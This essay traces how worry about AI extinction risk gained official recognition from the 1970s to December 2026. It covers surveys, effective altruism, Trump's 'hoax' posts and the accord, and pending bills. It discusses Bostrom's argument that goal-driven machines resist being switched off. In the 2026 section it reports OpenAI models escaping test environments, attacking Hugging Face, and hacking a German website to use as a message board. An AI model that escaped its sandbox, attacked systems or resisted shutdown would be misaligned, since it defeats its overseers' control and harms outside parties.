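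This caution was partly justified, because failed predictions are a good reason to distrust the next claim that human-level AI is near. They are not a reason to think that such a machine would be safe, but researchers who stopped expecting it soon had little reason to study its dangers, since a danger a century away can usually wait.

The field's forecasting record was also better than its reputation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and people still repeat the line. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got many things wrong, including Turing's first name. In Michie's poll, 42% of respondents thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away. Grace pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that almost three-quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong.

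### Science fiction, the singularity and the Singularity Institute

Novelists and film-makers took up the subject while most AI researchers avoided it. By the 1990s the best-known account of machines escaping control was *The Terminator*. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised another in a 1993 essay on the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass people and progress becomes too fast to follow. Vinge thought this could cause human extinction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was much more hopeful, and predicted that the singularity would arrive in 2045.

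In a 2003 book about threats to civilisation, the astronomer Martin Rees, who later helped found a Cambridge centre to study such dangers, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". He compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven. Burden and colleagues, who work on AI risk, call his scepticism "perfectly reasonable" because these ideas had neither a formal theory nor observations behind them.

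The organisation most closely associated with AI risk also took its name from the singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer with no university degree, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It originally meant to build a superintelligent machine that would be friendly to people, and only later concentrated on the dangers. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013.

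Yudkowsky had been active on mailing lists where transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, discussed the singularity. Cryonics was popular in the same circles, and Yudkowsky has written about signing up for it. According to Muehlhauser, the group was small and close-knit. Its members and their regular correspondents supplied 18 of the 65 forecasts in a widely used collection of predictions about human-level AI, compiled by contractors for Yudkowsky's institute. Someone looking into the subject in 2010 would therefore have found that much of the discussion came from people who knew each other, and would have been right not to treat those 18 forecasts as independent.

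A lack of credentials put off even sympathetic readers. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, advised donors against funding the Singularity Institute. One of his reasons was its lack of impressive endorsements, but he also criticised its arguments at length, so his objection was not only about reputation. Karnofsky later changed his mind about the danger, and Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, became one of the largest funders of work on it. That money helped the field but also tied AI risk to effective altruism.

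### The 2009 panel and overpopulation on Mars

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of 25 prominent researchers to consider AI's long-term future. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, and discussed these ideas together with science fiction, Kurzweil's writings and popular fear of robots.

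One of the panel's three groups reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and some members wanted more research to define the idea better and estimate its likelihood. Yet the same group proposed outreach to tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", although no one had yet done the research that might justify this reassurance. The interim report mentions a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but gives none beyond remarking that AI researchers themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing.

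Bart Selman of Cornell, the panel's co-chair, later gave a franker account in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that warnings about the risk had come "from outside AI" and that the panel felt they were too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. This is the best evidence from an insider that who gave the warnings affected the panel's judgment, though Selman was recalling events from about five years earlier. His claim that the warnings came from outside AI was only partly true. Good had been an insider, but he was 92 when the panel met, and the loudest advocates of the argument by then were not AI researchers. Specialists often have good reason to trust each other more than outsiders, but few specialists had studied this question.

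Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, was a member of the panel. In February 2015, while chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, he told an interviewer that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In his view, the problem might come in hundreds or thousands of years, and there was nothing useful to do about it yet. People shortened this into a slogan, and Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng used it about "killer robots" a year later.

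Ng also had a technical argument, reported in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Translation programs had read far more Chinese and English than any person could in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people. He argued that human learning must therefore work very differently, and that human-level AI would need new ideas. This was a fair point in 2015. But Ng also said that he saw no path for software to "turn evil" or become conscious, which is the danger in films. The machine in Wiener's example is neither evil nor conscious. The comparison with Mars also holds only if people would notice the danger approaching and still have enough time to deal with it.

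First-hand accounts describe open ridicule. David Krueger began studying machine learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, partly because AI worried him. He recalls telling fellow students over drinks that a superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", and they looked at him as if he were crazy. He had wondered whether experts had good reasons not to worry, but concluded that most had never thought about it. He also remembers his supervisor Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, saying that people who worried about this read too much science fiction. Bengio soon became less dismissive, and later became a leading advocate for taking the danger seriously.

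Krueger recalls that by about 2016 researchers had become polite but uninterested, as though he belonged to a cult and they wanted to change the subject. He wrote this account about a decade later, as a campaigner whose side had gained support, so hindsight may have affected the details. His remark about eating the earth would also have sounded odd from anyone.

### The first gains in respectability

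The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded an institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's future, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous to a much wider audience. He argues that an intelligent machine will not necessarily have humane goals, because almost any goal can go with almost any level of ability. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually achieve more of it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A very capable machine with a badly chosen goal would therefore tend to resist correction. Bostrom's example is a machine that turns the Earth into a factory to make as many paperclips as possible.

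Adding an off switch does not easily solve the problem. If the designers make the machine value being switched off less than finishing its task, it will try to stop people from pressing the switch, and if they make it value being switched off more, it will try to get people to press it. Nate Soares and colleagues at the renamed Singularity Institute analysed this problem mathematically and presented it as something researchers could work on.

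Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book. Krueger recalls that the publicity annoyed virtually all AI researchers but forced them to discuss the subject. Many dismissed the book as philosophy. Stuart Russell was harder to dismiss this way because he had co-written the standard AI textbook. He began speaking about the danger in 2013, and the next year he published a warning with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists. But Krueger remembers machine learning researchers writing Russell off as a specialist in "good old-fashioned AI", the approach that their own methods were replacing.

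In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about the technology. It kept journalists out so that participants could speak freely. An open letter released that month called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Horvitz, Selman and the founders of DeepMind, a leading AI company. Musk gave $10 million for the research.

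The letter succeeded partly because it was mild. It referred to avoiding "potential pitfalls" and did not mention extinction. A longer accompanying document did discuss machines that might resist being switched off. Krueger complained in an email at the time that this document lacked urgency, which he thought was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support".

In the summer of 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference, was dismayed to find it dominated by AI, and said so in an article for Vox. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he recalls thinking that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would be putting out big joint statements about it. Thousands of people, many of them computer scientists, had signed such a statement seven months before the conference, but it was easy to overlook because it was mild and did not read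 like a warning. Matthews also admits to a bias against anything "reeking of 'futurism'". He now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gives him a reason to be hard on his earlier self, but the Vox article shows that he held the view at the time.

In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its instructions don't forbid it. The paper made safety work look like ordinary engineering.

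### What AI researchers thought in private

Anonymous surveys are better evidence of opinion in the field than anecdotes. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Grace's group repeated the survey in mid-2022 with a larger sample.

| Survey | Replies | When human-level AI might arrive | How dangerous it might be |
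| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 | 67 | 42% said more than 50 years away | About half called the risk of a takeover negligible |
| 2016 | 352 (about 21% of those asked) | Even chance within about 45 years | Median 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction |
| 2022 | 738 (about 17%) | Even chance within about 37 years | Median again 5% |

In 2016, when the comparison with Mars was popular, the typical respondent thought there was a one in twenty chance of something like extinction. This looks like the gap between private belief and public talk that can indicate contamination, but answers to another question from 2016 suggest that most respondents thought the problem was real and could wait. They were apparently not hiding alarm. The survey described Russell's argument that a very capable machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous. About 70% of those who answered thought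 the argument pointed to a problem that was at least moderately important, and about 63% thought that working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

The survey figures are imprecise. About four-fifths of those contacted did not reply, and nobody knows whether they were more or less worried than those who did. Answers also depended on the wording. In 2016, respondents asked when machines could do every occupation gave dates more than 70 years later than those asked about every task. In 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI was 5%, but a separate group asked only about such outcomes caused by losing control of AI gave 10%, even though the narrower risk cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Many respondents had probably never thought about the question.

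### Was the doubt reasonable?

In his slides, Selman says AI researchers changed their minds because of technical progress, not because more credible people were giving the warnings. After more than 50 years, machines were beginning to see and hear. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto had won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, a program that learns from examples through layers of simple connected units. If researchers began to worry more because the technology had begun to work, their earlier lack of worry was at least partly a judgment about the evidence.

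The argument was also abstract. It assumed a machine that pursues a single goal as effectively as possible, and Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, don't behave like that. Nobody could test the claim on the systems of 2009, most of which did only one narrow task. Drexler's claims about assemblers couldn't be tested on existing technology either.

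Experts were less reliable about the pace of progress than they seemed. Many had abandoned neural networks before 2012. Krueger remembers a professor ending a short talk to students about them in 2009 with the conventional wisdom that they didn't work. In mid-2022 the typical respondent to Grace's survey still thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it that November.

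Doubt about timing also does not justify ignoring the danger. The median guesses in 2016 were a 50% chance of human-level AI within 45 years and a 5% chance that it would go extremely badly, which together give a 2.5% chance of both. The chance of an asteroid impact large enough to ruin harvests worldwide in the same period is about 0.009%, nearly 300 times smaller, yet NASA opened a planetary defence office that year. The comparison is rough, because the asteroid figure comes from counting craters and the AI figure comes from guesses that changed with the wording of the question. NASA also knew that it could act on the asteroid risk by searching for asteroids. But even if the AI guesses were ten times too high, they would have justified funding some research.

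Officials mostly followed the experts. In October 2016 a White House report on AI concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of safety, security and privacy while supporting research on the longer term. The report did not mock these worries, and its position was close to what most AI researchers believed. In 2021 the British government said in its national AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, but it proposed no rules to deal with that risk.

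The poor reputation of AI risk probably hindered research more than regulation. There seems to have been little that a government could usefully have required of AI developers in 2009, no matter who had asked. But Krueger's account suggests that ridicule discouraged the people best able to study the problem, at a time when a few dozen more researchers would have greatly enlarged the field.

### The collapse of FTX

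The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022 amid evidence that it had misused customers' money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's best-known donor. People had good reason to think less of the movement's leaders, some of whom had praised and advised him.

Survey data suggest that the damage was greatest among people who already knew the movement well. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, surveyed about 6,000 American adults early in 2022. Under 7% had heard of effective altruism by a generous test, and under 3% by a stricter one, so few adults had an opinion of it that could worsen. After the collapse, the group surveyed people involved in the movement. Their satisfaction with it had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, and just under a third said they had lost substantial trust in its leaders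 or public figures. The true loss was probably larger, because people who left in disgust were less likely to reply.

Neither survey covered officials or journalists, whose opinions mattered more for official recognition. The scandal's effect on them would be difficult to measure now, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. Any change in how they saw AI risk that winter could be due to the scandal, ChatGPT or both.

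The financial loss was easier to see. FTX's charitable fund had committed about $160 million in 2022, some of it to AI safety research. The fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, warning that many grants would probably go unpaid.

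## Has AI risk shed its stigma since 2023?

On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News told the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert thought "literally everyone on Earth will die" unless AI development stopped. Reporters and Jean-Pierre laughed. The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just made the prediction in *Time*. Some of the laughter was a response to Doocy's deadpan delivery, so it is only a rough measure of what officials thought.

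Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both the United States and China signed. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute at about the same time.

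AI systems hardly changed between the laughter at Peter Doocy's question in March 2023 and the statement on extinction risk in May. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the question, and nothing clearly more capable came out that spring. The argument that AI could wipe out humanity was decades old. The biggest change was who was making it, which suggests that reputation had mattered. But the request had also changed. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary, while the statement called for no specific measures. Officials had also begun discussing the risk before the statement appeared. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed.

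Advances in AI had helped prompt researchers to start warning about its risks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He had thought that general AI was decades away, but no longer did. So officials seem to have learned of the evidence indirectly, from trusted researchers whom it had already persuaded. This is a sensible way to learn for people who cannot judge the technology themselves.

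### The reversal of 2025

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. In February the successor to the Bletchley summit met in Paris as the "AI Action Summit". Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, though Britain objected partly because it was too weak on national security.

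Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By then the word "safety" had become contaminated, because many American conservatives associated "AI safety" with attempts to control what chatbots may say about politics.

Staff at Britain's institute kept studying whether models could escape human control after its name changed. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, announced that the institute would leave bias and free speech alone and concentrate on the most serious risks. The American centre's published mission listed cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons but not loss of control. Yet the White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for more research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

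Reputational contamination explains the new names better than it explains the new policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that nearly matched the best American ones, and both governments wanted investment. Two years had also passed since the extinction statement without a disaster, and many people probably counted that against the signatories, although none of them had predicted one by 2025.

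Some official interest continued under Trump. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models for review. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the review was voluntary, and the administration had shortened it to 30 days from the 90 in an earlier version.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

By the summer of 2026, people who warned about AI had incidents to cite. OpenAI reported that experimental models had broken out of their test environments, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. In early September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board.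 Company officials had known about the hack for weeks without disclosing it.

Congress was doing little about any of this. On 4 September, the Senate had another ten days of recess left (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

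Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) carried the Associated Press's account. Others had resigned with similar warnings, but far fewer people had noticed.

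| Resignation | Position | Views of the post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Joint head of a safety team at OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Member of Anthropic's safeguards team | About 1 million in two days |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Researcher at Anthropic | Over 100 million within days, and 173 million by 25 September |

Coxon was less prominent than Leike and said much the same thing, so neither standing nor novelty explains the difference. Lichtenberg attributes it to timing. Polls in February and March 2026 had shown most Americans turning against data centres. By September, 64% thought building them rapidly was a bad idea, and 77% worried that they would raise electricity prices. People who were already angry with the industry were ready to believe worse of it. If that is right, AI risk gained support through an association that has as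 little to do with the evidence as its old association with science fiction. The numbers may also reflect an availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible.

Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and agreed that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Both were criticising their employer in public, so self-interest is an unlikely motive. But they had chosen to work on safety, so they are not a random sample of AI researchers.

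Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause development. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. By early October, however, a deal still looked a long way off on the bill that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was reportedly preparing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

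Mainstream groups also joined in. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders warning of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The Center for AI Safety's political arm signed it, and so did Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. In 2015, very few mainstream groups would have signed a letter that raised the risk of extinction.

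### The "hoax" and the campaign against effective altruism

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. Trump answered on Monday with six social media posts. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world was wilder than the "Russia hoax" or the "Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) also reports that he accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

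Apart from his point about competition with China, Trump's argument grouped AI risk with things his supporters already disbelieved. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), the idea that someone had manufactured the panic came from Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. David Sacks, an adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a "psyop" timed for the midterm elections.

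The attack on effective altruism began the same week. An X account in the name of the Pentagon's chief technology officer published the post preferring "Americanism", and the White House reposted it. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an administration casting effective altruists as the enemy. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to push the military around.

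The following week, a memo by one of Trump's outside political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and quoted it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and valued "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". He also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, and brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without directly tying them to Amodei. None of this bears on whether anyone can control an advanced AI system, which makes the memo a clear example of an attempt to contaminate a claim.

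The memo does describe some real connections. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy. Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement, and Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Those ties can make such statements look evasive even when they are true. The movement also faces hostility from outside the right. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

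The campaign did not obviously reduce public concern. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll, taken after it began, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. They think anti-AI feeling grew. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without the attacks, so the attacks may still have limited that growth. The attacks may also have been aimed more at Republican officials than at the public.

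### Who was posting?

Johnston tried to find out who was spreading the attacks online. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected over 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts promoting the case against AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had existed for some time, but posts using each of them jumped immediately after Coxon resigned.

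Much of the posting came from an overlapping set of people and organizations with ties to the industry or the White House. They included the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, Sacks's podcast, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. Other frequent posters had no known industry ties, and a few of them were on the left and dismissed the warnings as hype.

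The analysis shows that interested parties posted heavily, but it is weak evidence that they coordinated. Accounts that dislike AI regulation would all have posted more in the week of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay even if they had never spoken to each other. Johnston also started from keywords typical of the attacks and picked out the accounts promoting them, so the sample cannot show how much of the wider criticism came from industry. Software that classifies posts makes mistakes, and people on X are not typical of the public.

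Johnston is a party to the dispute because he founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. In January he had suggested in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026) that similar posts by over a dozen conservative influencers were part of a coordinated effort against a bill on chip exports to China. He concedes that AI safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism, and claims that the accusation of running a paid campaign applies to both sides.

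### Is AI risk a funded ideological campaign?

The critics have a good deal of evidence for this. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation rooted in effective altruism, has funded much of the research and advocacy on AI risk. Scribner notes that it reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Its grantees train researchers, write policy papers and brief journalists, so when an official hears the same warning from five organisations, all five may have the same funder.

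Humans First, a campaign aimed at conservatives, strengthens the suspicion. One of its founders, Joe Allen, is a correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme. Allen told Transformer, for *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, that he had discussed creating the campaign in 2025 with the two top executives of the Center for AI Safety. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, calls the group a fake grassroots movement built by the effective altruist left. Allen has his own reasons for opposing AI and has spoken openly about the group's origins, so "fake" is too strong. But Humans First is not proof that conservatives reached the same conclusion independently.

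This argument justifies counting the warnings carefully, but not dismissing them. Hinton did not need a grant to become worried, and no foundation funded the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Donors also often fund research because they already believe a danger is real, as they do with diseases. Even if officials discount the groups that share a donor, they still have to explain why the worry was so common among the mostly academic researchers in the 2024 survey. Those researchers might be wrong, but nobody has shown that anyone paid for their answers.

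### Is it industry hype?

The opposite criticism comes mostly from the left. Critics such as AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, argue that companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound immensely powerful. This talk, they say, impresses investors, draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, and encourages rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic was preparing a record stock market flotation when Amodei issued his warning.

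The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the criticism most fully in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they share a dream of using artificial general intelligence (AGI) to create a utopia for improved humans. Believers founded or funded several of the companies now building AGI. In Gebru and Torres's account, fear of a bad superintelligence then becomes a reason to build a good one first, while underpaid data workers and victims of biased software suffer today.

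Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a definite purpose, but a system meant to do anything has none, so nobody can test it properly. They conclude that companies should build narrow systems instead. Someone worried about extinction could accept this whole argument. Their historical argument is much less persuasive, because an idea with ugly origins can still be correct, and the label also covers people who never belonged to any of the seven movements.

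In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the hype argument on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They found that headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments could not show whether officials, who have limited time, neglect one problem when they turn to the other.

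The events of 2026 also fit poorly with the idea that warnings about AI risk are marketing. Share prices fell after the September warnings. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who had as much to gain from hype as anyone, were promoting a more cheerful message. A company that wanted to advertise dangerous models probably would not have hidden the German incident. The argument that companies use the warnings to encourage regulation is more plausible, because a large company might accept an expensive rule if it hurt smaller rivals more.

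The two criticisms attribute the same warnings to opposite motives, either ideologues' wish to cripple the industry or the industry's wish to sell itself. Trump ran into this contradiction when he asked why AI companies wanted regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Different people may have different motives. But even if every motive were bad, that would only be a reason to ignore the warnings and go back to the other evidence. The escapes show that models can get out of test environments and attack real systems without being told to, but not that a future system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it, which people who fear extinction have to establish.

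### From "hoax" to accord

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in the federal government with "super intelligence", a term Bostrom had used for a possible cause of extinction. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) used it as a patriotic slogan, crediting Trump in its title with inaugurating an era of super intelligence.

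Trump also signed a one-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and X. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) lists its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, keep an internal team that checks the controls, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. The dangers covered include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that try to preserve themselves. Self-preservation is one of the oldest worries about AI. The first signatures the White House sought after the "hoax" remark included that of Anthropic's Amodei.

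The accord is not legally binding. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Vance made clear the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them. In early October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, adds that Clayton would also lead broader discussions of technology and the economy. By December the task force had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

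Trump's own language stayed mixed. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

### How far has official recognition gone?

By December 2026 all four major powers had at least discussed the risk formally. They differed mostly in what they required of companies.

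| | Hearings or reports | Standing office | Binding rules on catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Yes, since 2023 | CAISI, and the Super Intelligence Force | No federal law, but some state laws |
| Britain | Yes, since 2023 | AI Security Institute | None |
| European Union | Yes | AI Office | Yes, for the most capable general models |
| China | Yes | No single office like Britain's | General AI rules, mostly about content and security |

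The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code of practice that helps companies comply lists loss of control among them. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. France and Germany had tried to weaken the rules in 2023, mainly to protect their own AI companies, so the main obstacle was economic interest rather than embarrassment.

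Britain has one of the best-equipped offices for testing advanced models, but no law requires developers to submit their models for testing. China signed the Bletchley declaration, and a national standards committee there has published guidance that discusses loss of human control. China's binding rules, however, deal mainly with chatbot output. When Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned about AI in September 2026, his concern was foreign powers using it to disturb social order, which is a different danger from loss of control.

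Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious US federal bills that were pending in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

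The mildest bill, Democrat Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. CAISI, which had "safety" removed from its name in 2025, could therefore gain the strongest safety powers anyone in Congress has proposed. But the draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

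### Accepting the risk while rejecting the people

One reading is that officials now accept much of the risk but reject the people first linked to it. The renamed British institute fits this reading, as does the White House, which attacked effective altruists and then wrote some of their worries into an accord. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told reporters that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*), and he seems not to have been ridiculed for it.

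Officials have shunned people associated with AI risk less than their rhetoric suggests. Amodei was the administration's main target in September but one of its signatories by the end of the month. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between him and Trump because, a senior official later told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Groups with effective altruist funding sign joint letters with consumer organisations and have access to lawmakers. Insiders may still face retaliation for speaking up. OpenAI fired three employees in early October, and one of them blamed their concern for safety, but that is only one side's account of an employment dispute.

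The acceptance is also incomplete. American officials have mostly taken up dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, which they can address while the industry keeps growing. They have resisted the idea that development might have to slow down, even when the heads of the largest AI companies proposed it. Cost and the rivalry with China explain that resistance better than stigma does.

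## What allowed some concerns to become respectable?

By December 2026, governments had standing bodies for asteroids, climate change and AI, but none for the self-copying machines that Eric Drexler warned about. The table compares these four concerns with three that respected scientists raised with little stigma. Cryonics is not included because it was never a warning about a danger.

| Concern | Evidence adequate | Source of stigma | First official report | First standing programme | Years to report; to programme |
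| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid impacts | 1983 | The giggle factor, then weapons scientists | 1992 | 1998 | 9; 15 |
| Greenhouse warming | 1979 | Little at first, then green politics | 1965 | 1988 | None; 9 |
| Self-copying machines | Never (warning in 1986) | Science fiction and grey goo | 2004 | None | 18 from the warning; none yet |
| Loss of control of AI | 2016 | Science fiction, then effective altruism | 2016 | 2023 | None; 7 |
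| Ozone depletion | 1974 | Little | 1975 | 1975 | 1; 1 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Little | 1975 | 1974 | 2; 1 |
| Mirror life | December 2024 | Little | 2025 | None, but a US funding ban in 2026 | Under 1; none yet |

Every starting date is a judgment. For asteroids, it is the year Eugene Shoemaker published his impact rates, and Morrison's report counts as the first because NASA never released the one from 1981. For climate, it is the year of the Charney report. The AI date is the weakest because it is the year of Katja Grace's first survey of machine learning researchers, which collected opinions, not measurements. The 2016 White House report counts as official even though it set the problem aside. For the last three rows, the starting date is when scientists first published the warning, which is early and, if anything, makes these cases look slower.

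Other reasonable starting dates give very different delays. The asteroid programme came 57 years after Fletcher Watson's 1941 warning but only six years after Morrison's report. The first AI safety institutes came 58 years after I. J. Good's paper on the intelligence explosion, but someone who thinks the evidence arrived with GPT-4 would say there was no delay.

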